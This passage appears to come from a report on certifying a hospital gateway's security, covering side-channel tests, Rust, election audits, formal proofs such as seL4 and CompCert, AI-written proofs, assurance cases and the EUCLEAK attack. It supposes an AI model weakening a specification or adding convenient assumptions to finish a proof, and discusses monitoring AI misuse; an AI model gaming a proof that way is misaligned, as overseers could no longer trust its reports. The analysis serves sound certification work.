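where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of measurements in the two groups. The chip fails if t is above 4.5 or below −4.5. Noise alone produces a value that extreme about seven times in a million. But a recording may cover 100,000 moments, and if these were independent, a chip with no leak would have about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. The tester therefore repeats the experiment and counts a failure only if the same moment fails both times, in the same direction.

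Whether the chip passes depends on how many measurements the laboratory takes. Suppose the two averages differ by 1% of the noise's standard deviation. With 10,000 measurements in each group, t will be around 0.7 and the chip will probably pass. With a million in each group, t will be around 7 and the chip will almost certainly fail. The laboratory should therefore take at least as many measurements as the attacker described in the security claim could.

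The standard test also compares only averages. Designers often protect a chip by splitting each secret into random parts, so that the average measurement at any one moment reveals nothing about the secret. An attacker may still learn the secret by combining measurements from two moments, which takes a further test to detect. A pass also doesn't cover signals or operations that the laboratory didn't measure, or attacks that disturb the chip, such as a sudden change in voltage that makes it skip a check. In 2024 researchers found a timing leak in certified security chips and used it in an attack called EUCLEAK.

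Failing the test doesn't prove that anyone can recover the key, since the leak may be too small or may concern harmless data. A laboratory would still have to estimate how much work an attack takes before scoring it. If all the gateways share a key, an attacker can measure a second-hand unit at home and use its key against 400 hospitals, but if each unit has its own key, the one he recovers may be useless.

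### Removing a class of flaw

Fuzzing is especially good at finding memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write outside the memory set aside for its data. An attacker may use one to copy passwords out of memory or run their own code. Such flaws are common in programs written in C and C++, because programmers using these languages must make sure each memory access is safe.

Memory-safe languages, such as Rust, prevent most of these mistakes. The Rust compiler rejects code that breaks its rules for using memory. If the compiler cannot verify in advance that an access will be within bounds, it adds a check that stops the program if the access is out of bounds. These protections work the same way whether the bad input comes from an accident, a fuzzer or an attacker with a new idea.

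The best large-scale evidence comes from Google, which has been writing more and more of Android in Rust. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's memory-safety vulnerabilities fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 a year by 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025), published in November 2025, reports that memory-safety flaws made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time, and gives 70% as the usual share in the industry. The fall in the yearly count is the better evidence, because the share would also fall if other kinds of flaw became more common.

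Vander Stoep also compares the vulnerability rates of the two kinds of code. Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one vulnerability is very uncertain, but even the upper end of its 95% interval is about 1.1 per million lines, roughly 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++.

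This comparison has the same weakness as a record with no observed attacks, because it counts only the flaws that somebody found. Much of the Rust code is newer, so researchers and attackers have had less time to study it. But this is unlikely to explain a nearly thousandfold difference, especially since the compiler's rules give a clear reason to expect fewer flaws in Rust code.

The most serious objection concerns "unsafe" Rust. Programmers sometimes have to mark a section of code as unsafe, for example to control hardware, and the compiler then allows some operations it would otherwise forbid. About 4% of Android's Rust, some 200,000 lines, is in such sections. If those lines had memory-safety flaws at the same rate as C and C++, they would contain about 200, but Google had found one in all its Rust code. Vander Stoep suggests that unsafe sections do better because most of Rust's checks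 still apply there, programmers keep the sections small, and reviewers examine them more carefully.

Google found the one flaw, which was in a program for reading images, before it reached a public release. Android's memory manager had also made the flaw impossible to exploit by placing areas that programs can't access next to large blocks of memory. A program that writes past the end of such a block crashes instead of silently damaging other data. But the crash reports didn't make the cause clear, which slowed Google's response. A certifier should therefore ask for other protections even around memory-safe code, and check that the developer can interpret its crash reports.

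Most of Android's remaining vulnerabilities are of kinds that Rust doesn't prevent. The industrial controllers that obeyed commands from anyone would still have done so if written in Rust. Machine-checked proofs can cover more kinds of failure, but they take much more work.

If the gateway's developer rewrote the login software in Rust, the five-year record, which was weak evidence anyway, would no longer apply. The new code could still contain mistakes in its login rules, and the red team would have to test it from the beginning. It would be less work to rewrite only the part that reads messages from the internet before login. Google has done something similar in Chromium, the basis of its Chrome browser, by replacing the code that reads certain images, fonts and data files.

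### Checking the outcome of an election

Election officials can sometimes confirm a result without showing that the computers that produced it are secure. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe the risk-limiting audit, in which people examine a random sample of paper ballots by hand to check that the machines found the real winner. Stark (2022) defines the risk limit as the maximum chance that, if the reported outcome is wrong, the audit will fail to correct it before it becomes final. A 5% risk limit therefore means that if the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of correcting the result, not that the reported winner has a 5% chance of having lost.

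In a ballot-polling audit, officials examine the sampled paper ballots without comparing them with the machines' record of each ballot. The best-known method is BRAVO, which Lindeman, Stark and Yates published in 2012. Suppose the machines report that Smith beat Jones by 55% to 45%. Officials start with a score of 1 and draw ballots at random. They multiply the score by 0.55/0.50 = 1.1 for each Smith ballot and by 0.45/0.50 = 0.9 for each Jones ballot. If the score reaches 20, they stop and confirm the result. If it stays low, they eventually count every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the winner.

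The target is 20 because the risk limit is 1/20. If the machines were wrong and the election was really a tie, a Smith ballot and a Jones ballot are equally likely, so the average multiplier is (1.1 + 0.9)/2 = 1 and the score does not rise on average. If more than one audit in twenty reached a score of 20, the average score would be above 1, which is impossible. The chance of wrongly confirming Smith is therefore at most 5%, and it is smaller still if Jones really won.

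If the reported shares are right, the score does tend to rise. The natural logarithm of the score goes up by 0.0953 for a Smith ballot and down by 0.1054 for a Jones ballot, so the average gain per ballot is

> 0.55 × 0.0953 − 0.45 × 0.1054 ≈ 0.0050

The logarithm of 20 is 3.00, so the audit needs about 3.00 ÷ 0.0050, or roughly 600 ballots on average. This number hardly depends on whether 100,000 or 10 million people voted, but it grows quickly as the margin shrinks, reaching about 60,000 ballots for a 1% margin. The average can be a poor guide for officials planning the work, because the number of ballots a particular audit needs can vary by a factor of ten or more, according to the online calculator *rlacalc*.

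A comparison audit needs fewer ballots, but the machines must keep a record of how they read each one. Officials draw ballots at random and compare the paper with that record. Changing a Jones vote into a Smith vote moves the margin by two votes, so to turn a tie into a 10% lead, the machines must have misread at least 5% of the ballots. If they did, the chance that 59 random ballots all match is at most 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. This is the rule of three again, and it works here even against an attacker, who can choose which votes to change but not which ballots officials will draw, provided they draw the sample after the machines' records are final.

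### Software independence and its limits

These audits work only if the voting system is software-independent. In 2006 Ronald Rivest and John Wack defined this to mean that an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome. A system with hand-marked paper ballots can meet this condition because the software cannot alter the paper. If a system stores votes only in a computer, a recount would use the same records that an attacker may have changed, so the system does not meet the condition. Even when a system is software-independent, somebody still has to protect the paper and examine it.

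Machines that print a voter's choices on paper are a harder case. *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits* argues that most voters evidently don't check these printouts. If a voter does notice an error, officials can't tell whether the voter or the machine made it. A machine could therefore print the wrong name on some ballots, and an audit would not detect this because it limits only the risk that the paper was miscounted.

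Few other systems allow a check this strong. People must be able to define the right outcome exactly, confirm it with evidence that the system's software cannot alter, and correct a mistake before it does serious harm. Bank payments often qualify, because the bank and the customer keep separate records and can compare them. Some calculations also qualify. For example, anyone can check the factors of a large number by multiplying them on another computer, without trusting the program that found them.

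This kind of check can cover only part of the claim about the gateway. A hospital could keep a copy of its patient records on a separate system that the gateway cannot reach, record authorised changes there independently, and compare a random sample of records between the two systems each week. This could reveal an attacker who altered thousands of records. It would probably miss one who changed a single patient's allergies, since a sample of 59 out of 500,000 records has only about a one in 8,500 chance of including that patient. An election audit can use a small sample because changing the winner usually requires changing many votes.

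Comparing records can't show that nobody read them, because a patient's file looks the same after an intruder has copied it. The hospital also can't undo the disclosure. To support the claim that nobody read the records, the certifier still needs evidence about the gateway itself.

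## Formal verification: what a proof covers and what it leaves open

Fuzzing tries only some of the inputs a program could receive, and an attacker may use one that the fuzzer missed. Formal verification uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a system satisfies a written specification, and the proof can cover every input. If the gateway's developer could prove that no outsider can read a patient record, the certifier wouldn't need to estimate how many attackers had tried. Real proofs cover less than that, so the certifier has to find out what they leave open.

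### How a proof covers every input

A security proof has five parts. The specification states what the system must always or never do. The model describes the system in mathematical terms. The assumptions are statements accepted without proof, such as that the processor works as its manual describes. The proof itself derives the specification from the model and the assumptions, and the checker is a program that confirms each step.

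Suppose the gateway uses a two-line rule to decide who may see a patient record:

> 1. If the user's hospital number equals the record's hospital number, show the record.
> 2. Otherwise, refuse.

The specification requires that the gateway never show a record to a user whose hospital number differs from the record's. If each number has 32 bits, there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of user and record numbers, and testing them all at a thousand a second would take about 585 million years.

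The proof is short. Any two numbers are either equal or different. If they are equal, the specification forbids nothing. If they differ, line 1 doesn't apply, so line 2 refuses. The specification therefore holds for every pair.

Suppose a programmer adds an exception that shows every record to users with hospital number 4,000,000,001, which the developer's own engineers use. A million random tests would have only about a one in 4,300 chance of including that number. The proof would fail even if nobody suspected the exception, because different hospital numbers would no longer guarantee that access is refused.

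The gateway may be insecure even if the proof is correct and the checker accepts it. Suppose new employees and new records both have hospital number 0 until a clerk fills in the right one. A new employee can then read unassigned records from every hospital, and the specification still holds because the numbers match. The proof also assumes that the user's number is genuine. If the gateway takes it from a message sent by the user's browser, an attacker can put in any number. If the gateway keeps copies of recent records in a file that anyone can open, the proof doesn't cover that file, because the model contains only the two lines.

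### seL4

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. A fault in the microkernel can undo every protection that depends on it. Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, finished the first proof of seL4 in July 2009. The group reports that the kernel had 8,700 lines of C code, of which the proof covered 7,500. The proof was 200,000 lines long, or about 27 lines for each line of verified code.

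The first proof established functional correctness, which means that the code does only what its specification allows. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes three versions of the kernel: a short abstract specification, a detailed design and the C code. The team proved that the design does only what the specification allows, and that the code does only what the design allows. Anything they then proved about the specification also held for the code, with a few exceptions that they had to handle separately.

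Because of this, it took much less work to prove that the kernel enforces integrity and confidentiality between programs. Confidentiality is harder to state than integrity, because reading a secret may leave no visible change. The team compared two imaginary runs of the system in which everything one program can read is the same, but the secrets elsewhere differ. If everything that program can read is still the same after every possible step, no information about the secrets has reached it. The original kernel didn't meet this condition, because which program ran next could depend on other programs' data, so the team changed the kernel.

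| Work on seL4 | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Proving functional correctness, including 9 years on general tools | 20.5 |
| Proving integrity and confidentiality | 4.1 |
| Proving that the compiled program matches the C code | 2 |

Klein and colleagues estimated that the seL4 kernel and its correctness proof cost $362 per line of code, and that a team could repeat the work for a new kernel at $127 per line. They compare this with an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for EAL6, the second-highest Common Criteria level. Even EAL7, the highest, does not require a formal link between the design and the code. But the gateway is probably much larger than seL4. If it has 500,000 lines, the work would cost about $64 million at the lower rate, which would be hard to recover from 400 hospitals.

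The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the seL4 kernel's proofs hold. About 340 lines of hand-written machine instructions on Arm processors and about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel must be correct. The hardware must behave as the model describes. Devices that can write directly to memory, such as some network cards, must be absent or behave properly. A reviewer can check a list like this far more easily than the whole kernel.

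### The timing attacks

One of the hardware assumptions turned out to be very important. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which programs share. If one program fills the cache, the next program's reads take slightly longer, and by timing them it can learn something about what the first program was doing. The Spectre attacks, disclosed by researchers in January 2018, exploit the way a processor predicts which instructions come next and runs them early. The processor discards the results of a wrong prediction, but traces remain in the cache, and an attacker can recover secrets by timing memory reads.

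Böhme presents Spectre as a violation of seL4's confidentiality guarantee. This is a little unfair, because Klein and colleagues had warned in 2014 that their models did not include time and that the theorem proved very little about timing leaks. The theorem is still true, but a buyer who had read only that seL4 provably enforces confidentiality would have expected protection that seL4 did not provide.

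Since then, researchers have tried to extend the protection to timing leaks. *Time Protection* (Ge and colleagues, 2018) describes a version of seL4 that gives programs separate parts of the cache or clears shared parts before the next program runs. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison) explains that the processors Ge and colleagues tested had no way to clear some hidden state, so no operating system could close every leak on them. A newer experimental processor has the missing features, but the proof that seL4 uses them correctly was still under way in September, according to the seL4 Summit (2026) programme.

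Proofcraft (2026), a company that maintains the proofs, announced in August that seL4's security proofs were complete for 64-bit Arm processors, though the proofs still exclude timing. Sison also points out that nobody has yet proved that the kernel does everything its reference manual leads programmers to expect, because the manual is in English and the proof concerns a separate mathematical specification. A certifier who sees "security proofs complete" should ask which specification the proofs concern.

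### Evidence that proofs work

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no functional correctness defects in the seL4 kernel's verified code since 2009, through more than 15 years of testing and use. In the same period, people found defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel.

The seL4 Foundation promotes seL4, but its release notes support the pattern of flaws appearing in code the proofs don't cover. *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a flaw that let a program crash the kernel. It had existed since release 4.0.0, but only in unverified versions for x86 processors. Engineers found several of the flaws listed in *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) while extending the proofs to new versions. In *seL4 News*, the foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting a number of issues, for the next release, in code outside the proofs. Anthropic's audit concentrated on unverified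 code, so it doesn't show that the same searchers would have found no flaws in the verified code.

Compilers, which translate source code into machine instructions, offer a fairer comparison. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that its main stages preserve a program's meaning. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested it alongside other compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each print a number calculated from the program's variables. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If the numbers differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake.

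"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports tests of 11 compilers using Csmith, a random program generator. The tests found more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in the formally verified compiler CompCert. They found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler but none in those of CompCert. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a case of silently wrong code. This null result is strong evidence because Csmith had found that kind of error in all the other compilers, which showed that it could detect them.

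CompCert's bugs were in parts the proof did not cover. In one case, its model of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert produced an instruction that the real processor could not represent. A later program in the compilation process rejected it.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for flaws in three verified research prototypes: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several computers and uses a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to make the copies agree. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it with damaged files and with lost or repeated network messages. They found 16 bugs:

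| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A specially written request let a user inject commands into Verdi |
| Verification tools | 3 | If IronFleet's proving program crashed, its build tool reported that the code had passed |
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed the system to carry out a repeated request twice |

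IronFleet's developers disputed that the last example was a bug, because they understood the required property differently. A certifier should settle such differences before anyone starts a proof.

Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols and found none. In one year of bug reports for four unverified systems, they found 12 bugs in the corresponding parts. The unverified systems were mostly much larger and had many more users, so the counts don't measure how much the proofs helped. But there is good reason to expect fewer bugs in verified code, because a mistake there can survive only if a matching mistake in the specification or the tools hides it.

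For the gateway, the dangerous edges are the database, the update mechanism and the code that reads messages from the internet. If the developer proves the login rules correct, the red team should spend most of its time on these three parts.

### KRACK

A proof can also cover the right protocol but not the way devices use it. In 2005, researchers at Stanford proved that when a device and a router agree on a key under WPA2, the standard protection for Wi-Fi, the key stays secret and each side can confirm who the other is. In 2017, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack on WPA2.

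The exchange has four messages. When the device receives the third, it installs the key, meaning it starts encrypting data with it. Because radio messages often get lost, the router sends the third message again if it doesn't receive the fourth.

An attacker within range blocks the fourth message, so the router repeats the third, and the device installs the same key again and resets its packet counter. The device encrypts each packet by combining it with a stream of digits calculated from the key and the counter, so after the reset it uses the same streams again. If the attacker can guess the contents of one packet, he can work out its stream and read the other packet encrypted with it.

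The 2005 proof still holds, because the attacker never learns the key and both sides are who they claim to be. But the proof did not model when a device installs a key, or what happens if it installs the same key twice. Developers fixed the problem by making devices refuse to install a key already in use. The flaw had been in the standard since 2004, and a proof about the messages alone was unlikely to reveal it.

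### The case against security proofs

Ross Anderson and Nicholas Boucher, security researchers at Cambridge, have argued that cases like KRACK are common and that the field learns too little from them. In their first example, Anderson himself used a formal logic to verify an electronic purse, showing that each electronic cheque was recent and carried the right key. He and his colleagues later found that the system used two keys and did not link them properly.

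Another example is SSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers. In 2002 cryptographers proved that its encryption was secure. Seven years later other cryptographers broke it by exploiting the encrypted field that gives each message's length, which the proof had left out. An attacker could learn part of an encrypted message by sending altered data and observing how much more data the server waited for.

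Anderson and Boucher think proofs miss errors partly for social reasons. People who write proofs share habits about what to include, and errors often lie in what those habits leave out. They describe the IBM 4758, a tamper-resistant processor used by banks, which had a US government certificate at the highest level. Researchers got around its strong hardware through flaws in its software commands. IBM had ten months' warning, but its hardware and software teams spent the time arguing about whose fault it was.

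Some security proofs, such as a proof that a cipher resists a particular technique, cover only attacks people already know. The cryptographer Donald Davies reportedly thought security proofs in general were pointless because of this limit. That limit does not apply to seL4's integrity theorem, which covers any program an attacker might run, without reference to particular attacks.

Defenders of verification also argue that verifiers increasingly describe their work as modelling, and that a model can be correct and still omit something. Anderson and Boucher partly accept this. For example, some later attacks on TLS, which protects web traffic, used features added after a researcher verified an early version. This is a fair defence of the researcher, but it doesn't help a hospital that relied on a system because it was described as "proved".

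Klein and colleagues had already answered part of the criticism. They wrote that security proofs fail because the logic is wrong, the assumptions are unrealistic, or the property doesn't mean what people thought. A good proof checker nearly eliminates the first problem, which caused some of the failures on Anderson and Boucher's list, but the other two need human judgment.

The list also includes only failed proofs, so it can't be used to work out how often proofs fail or how the same systems would have fared without them. The compiler tests are better evidence on this, and they favour proofs. Anderson and Boucher's examples are more useful as a guide to where a certifier should look, such as at error handling, repeated messages and boundaries between teams.

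### A certified radius for image classifiers

Nobody can write a full specification of what makes a picture a cat, so machine learning researchers instead prove only that small changes to a particular picture won't change how a model classifies it. This property is called certified robustness. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives a widely used method for proving it.

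The method makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, asks the classifier to label them all, and gives the most common label as its answer. That answer cannot change if the attacker's alteration is smaller than

> R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value. The probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label is at least p_A, and the probability that it gets any particular other label is at most p_B. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. R is the certified radius, a distance measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values.

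With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.326 and Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −2.326, so

> R = 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.16

The formula comes from the worst case. An alteration of size r shifts the distribution of noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. At worst, p_A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), where Φ converts a position into a probability, and p_B rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + r/σ). Both reach 50% at r = 1.16, so the original label remains the most probable under any smaller alteration. This holds for any classifier, so nobody needs to know how the classifier works or which attack to expect.

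The tester has to use sampling to estimate p_A, the probability that a noisy copy of the input gets label A. If about 300 noisy copies all get that label, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that p_A is at least 0.99. The result therefore depends on a statistical test as well as a proof.

A radius of 1.16 is small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes its three colour values by 1 each, a distance of √3, or 1.73, which is outside the radius. A change of 1.16 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture alters each value by about 0.003, less than one step on the usual scale of 256 levels. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes pictures harder to label correctly.

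This method does not certify how a language model behaves. An attacker can rewrite a whole request, so the dangerous rewordings don't all lie within a small distance of the original. The model also produces long answers instead of choosing from a few labels, and nobody has a mathematical definition of a harmful answer. Even a valid radius would cover only one request, while a certifier needs a claim about every request users might make. Researchers have adapted related methods to filters that label a request as safe or harmful, and can guarantee that a limited number of added words won't change the label. That guarantee doesn't cover what the model does with requests that pass the filter.

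### Proofs written by AI

Proofs have begun to take less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods company, had used the Claude model to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The proofs concern the compiled code, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. The work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, even though the libraries came from a Google project that fuzzes open-source software.

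The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) average about 1.5 million lines per library. By 2014, seL4's proofs and specifications had reached 480,000 lines. No certifier can read proofs this long, but nobody has to if the proof checker is reliable. Someone still has to read the specifications and decide whether they describe what users need.

Another Anthropic study shows how much depends on having the right specification. Antipov (2026), in *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы*, reports that the company asked its model Mythos 5 to find 21 logic errors that developers had already fixed in four programs. In one method, the model tried to prove informally, without a proof checker, that the code was correct, and looked for where the argument failed. This method found all 21 errors when researchers told the model which rule each one broke. Without the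 rule it found 8, fewer than the 11 the model found through ordinary code review. Fuzzing found only one, even with checks based on the rules. The sample is small, and newer models may remember some of the old errors, but the gap between 21 and 8 is large.

As proofs become easier to produce, much of the work therefore shifts to specifications. Experts have plenty of time during a 20-person-year proof to notice that it leaves out something important. If a program can produce a proof in a few days, the gateway's developer could have it prove whatever is easiest and advertise the product as "formally verified". An AI model told to finish a proof might also weaken the specification or add a convenient assumption.

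Fonseca and colleagues suggest deliberately breaking the code and running the proof again, which works like a positive control. Their tool made random changes to IronFleet until it found some that disabled the protection against repeated requests but still passed verification. The specification therefore did not require that protection. For the gateway, a tester could delete the line that compares passwords. If the proof still passes, the specification does not require a correct password.

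The checker may need testing too. Linux lets programs run small pieces of code inside its kernel after the eBPF verifier has checked that each piece is safe. Antipov reports that Claude found more than a hundred violations of correctness in this verifier. In one, the verifier treated the lower 32 bits of a memory address as never all zero because the whole address is never zero. The lower half of a nonzero 64-bit address can be all zeros, and the mistake, which dated from 2020, let dangerous code through. Claude also found several dozen cases in which the Rust compiler breaks its own safety rules, so the protection a memory-safe language offers also depends on a checker that can be wrong.

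Isabelle, which checks most of seL4's proofs, is less exposed to this problem. It is designed so that people have to trust only a small amount of its code, and a separate program can recheck its proofs.

### What to ask about a proof

If the developer offers a proof about the gateway, the certifier should ask the following questions.

- What exactly does the specification promise, in words a hospital would understand, and who other than the developer has reviewed it?
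- Does the proof cover the design, the source code or the compiled program, and is it the version and configuration that hospitals run?
- Which parts of the product are outside the proof, and who has tested the places where they meet the verified part?
- What does the model leave out? Time, power use, repeated messages, crashes and restarts are common omissions.
- What are the assumptions, who checked each one, and what would make it false? A proof that relies on a cipher may lose its value if someone breaks the cipher, as the announcements of December 2026 showed could happen.
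- Does the proof contain any unproved steps? Isabelle lets people mark a gap with the word "sorry" and continue, and seL4's first proof was finished only when none remained.
- Can an independent laboratory run the checker again, and does it reject false statements and deliberately broken code?
- Who will repair the proof when the developer changes the product?

The certifier can use the answers to decide how much weight to give the proof. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the gateway has a flaw, and a 60% chance that any such flaw would be one the proof rules out. A sound proof then has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 and lowers the chance of a flaw to 29%, about as much as a red team that finds nothing but would miss 40% of flaws. If the certifier also allows a 5% chance that a faulty proof would hide a flaw it claims to rule out, the result rises only to 30%. Extending the proof to cover 90%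 of likely flaws would lower it to 9%, or 13% with the same 5% allowance. The certifier should therefore usually spend more time checking what the proof covers than rechecking its logic.

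## Combining the evidence and issuing a certificate with limits

The gateway's certifier now has three pieces of evidence in the developer's favour. Hospitals have reported no breach in five years, a red team has found no way in, and weeks of fuzzing have produced no crash that an attacker could use. Each alone leaves a lot of doubt. If the developer has no proof to offer, the certifier has to work out how far the three together support the claim, and what to do about the remaining doubt.

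### Writing the argument down

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim, through sub-claims, to the evidence for it. Safety engineers have used such arguments for years, and Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato (2020), in *Security Assurance Cases*, describe their spread to security, partly because new standards for products such as cars call for one. The gateway's case might begin like this:

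> No outsider without a login can read or alter patient records with an attack scoring 13 points or fewer, because:
>
> 1. the login page admits only people with a valid login (red team, fuzzing, no observed attacks);
> 2. hospitals keep the administration page off the internet (scan of public addresses);
> 3. the update mechanism installs only the developer's own updates (red team);
> 4. the third-party software has no flaw that such an attacker could use (red team, fuzzing);
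> 5. there is no other way in.

An ordinary test report would probably leave out the fifth statement, which is the easiest to doubt. For example, the developer's engineers might have a support account that bypasses the login page. Once the statement is written down, a reviewer can ask who checked it.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from the evidence to the claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a researcher showing a way past the login page. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. If the red team found only one of five flaws planted in the update mechanism, its failure to find any real flaws there is poor evidence that there are none. An undercutting defeater is a reason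 to doubt that the claim follows from the evidence, even if the evidence is good. For example, the red team may have done excellent work on version 6.1 when the certificate is for version 6.2.

In Barrett and colleagues' method, an open defeater leaves the claim it affects, and every claim above it, unsupported. Someone has to refute the defeater, change the product or the argument, or openly accept the remaining doubt as a risk. The developer's staff are poorly suited to looking for defeaters because they want the case to succeed. Barrett and colleagues recommend having outsiders look for faults, and cite a missile defence system in which external reviewers discovered a risk of accidental launch.

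### When the monitoring is itself in doubt

Barrett and colleagues apply the method, with invented details, to an AI model that criminals might misuse for hacking. A developer can't test a model's ability to help with a kind of attack that nobody has thought of, so the argument relies on watching for such attacks after release. The claim is that the developer will detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Under this plan, monitoring detects every novel attack within one day, staff revise the safety case within the next five days, and the developer takes the model offline within one more.

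The first step has an obvious defeater, which is that attackers sometimes exploit a flaw for a long time before anyone notices, and they try to avoid any monitoring they know about. The monitoring team's own records can't rule this out, because they don't include the attacks the team missed. The last step also has a defeater, since a successful drill doesn't show that executives would shut down a profitable product under pressure.

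Barrett and colleagues illustrate the arithmetic by assigning 60% confidence to the detection step, 90% to the revision and 80% to the shutdown. Multiplying these gives 43%, and including four supporting assumptions, such as that no time passes between the steps, lowers the result to 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts instead of multiplying the confidences, gives zero confidence. For 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, each of the seven components would need about 99.3%.

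A case with more steps scores worse on this arithmetic, even if the extra steps are there only because its writers were more careful. That is one reason not to take the total literally. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners viewed such numbers negatively and one viewed them positively. Mohamad and colleagues reviewed 51 papers on security assurance cases and found that researchers had done little to validate their methods for building these cases.

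Barrett and colleagues also tried to make the estimates more reproducible. They prompted 50 copies of a language model, each playing a different expert, to estimate how likely each defeater was to hold. The estimated chance that cyber risks would outpace monitoring was 71%, and repeated runs gave similar results. But agreement among copies of one model is weak evidence that an estimate is right, because the copies may all make the same mistake. Red teams hired by the same certifier can also share mistakes.

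### The gateway's odds

Every step in the seven-day argument has to hold, so each added step lowers confidence. The gateway's three pieces of evidence instead all bear on the same question, whether an exploitable flaw exists. Each can lower the estimated chance of a flaw, and the certifier combines them by multiplying their likelihood ratios.

The decoys suggested about eight serious attempts a year, but they measured only recent interest, so the certifier assumes an average of two a year over the five years. The certifier also assumes a 10% chance of success against a flaw and a 20% chance of detection. If a flaw exists, the silence formula then gives the probability of a quiet record as exp(−2 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 5), or 0.82. The red team found six of ten planted flaws, so the certifier assumes a 0.4 probability that it would miss a real one. The laboratory judges that fuzzing would have revealed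 30% of the flaws that might exist, which gives a 0.7 probability that fuzzing would miss one.

| Evidence, added in turn | Likelihood ratio | Odds of a flaw | Chance of a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | – | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Quiet record | 0.82 | 0.82 to 1 | 45% |
| Red team's null result | 0.4 | 0.33 to 1 | 25% |
| Fuzzing | 0.7 | 0.23 to 1 | 19% |
| Second null result, from an independent team | 0.4 | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |
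| Or from a team with the same blind spot | 1 | 0.23 to 1 | 19% |

The last two rows describe teams with the same 40% miss rate. But if the second team uses the same tools and has the same training as the first, it may miss exactly the same flaws. In that case, if the first team finds nothing, the second will find nothing too, and its report will add no information.

Most pairs of teams fall in between. Suppose no team of this type would find 30% of possible flaws, and each team independently misses one in seven of the rest. Each team's miss rate is still 40%, but a second null result lowers the chance of a flaw only to 15%, and ten null results leave it at about 15%. A certifier who treated the ten teams as independent would calculate 0.4¹⁰ and conclude that the chance of a flaw was about one in 17,000.

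The three original pieces of evidence may overlap too. A flaw that escaped real attackers for five years is probably also hard for the red team to find. Without assuming independence, the certifier can say only that the chance of all three coming out clean despite a flaw is at most the smallest of the three ratios, 0.4, so the chance of a flaw is at most 29%. The true figure could also be below 19% if fuzzing is good at finding the flaws the red team misses, which is a reason to prefer different kinds of evidence.

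The certifier can check whether a second team misses different flaws from the first by testing both teams on the same ten planted flaws. If each team misses four and their misses are unrelated, they should have one or two misses in common. If both miss the same four, the second team's report deserves little weight.

All of these figures also depend on the prior. If the certifier starts with a 90% chance of a flaw instead of 50%, the original three pieces of evidence leave a 67% chance, and an independent second team lowers that only to 45%.

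### EUCLEAK

In September 2024 Thomas Roche of the security firm NinjaLab disclosed a flaw in the cryptographic software on Infineon's chips. Infineon is one of the largest manufacturers of secure elements, small chips that keep secret keys in products such as passports, bank cards and login tokens. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest level.

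Roche (2025), in *EUCLEAK*, sets out how the attack works. The chip signs messages with a method called ECDSA. For each signature it picks a new secret number, k, and calculates

> s = (h + r × d) ÷ k

where h comes from the message, r is a public number calculated from k, and d is the private key that the chip exists to protect. All the arithmetic is modulo a large fixed number, so "dividing by k" means multiplying by a number that the chip first has to work out. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the formula and get the key, since d = (s × k − h) ÷ r.

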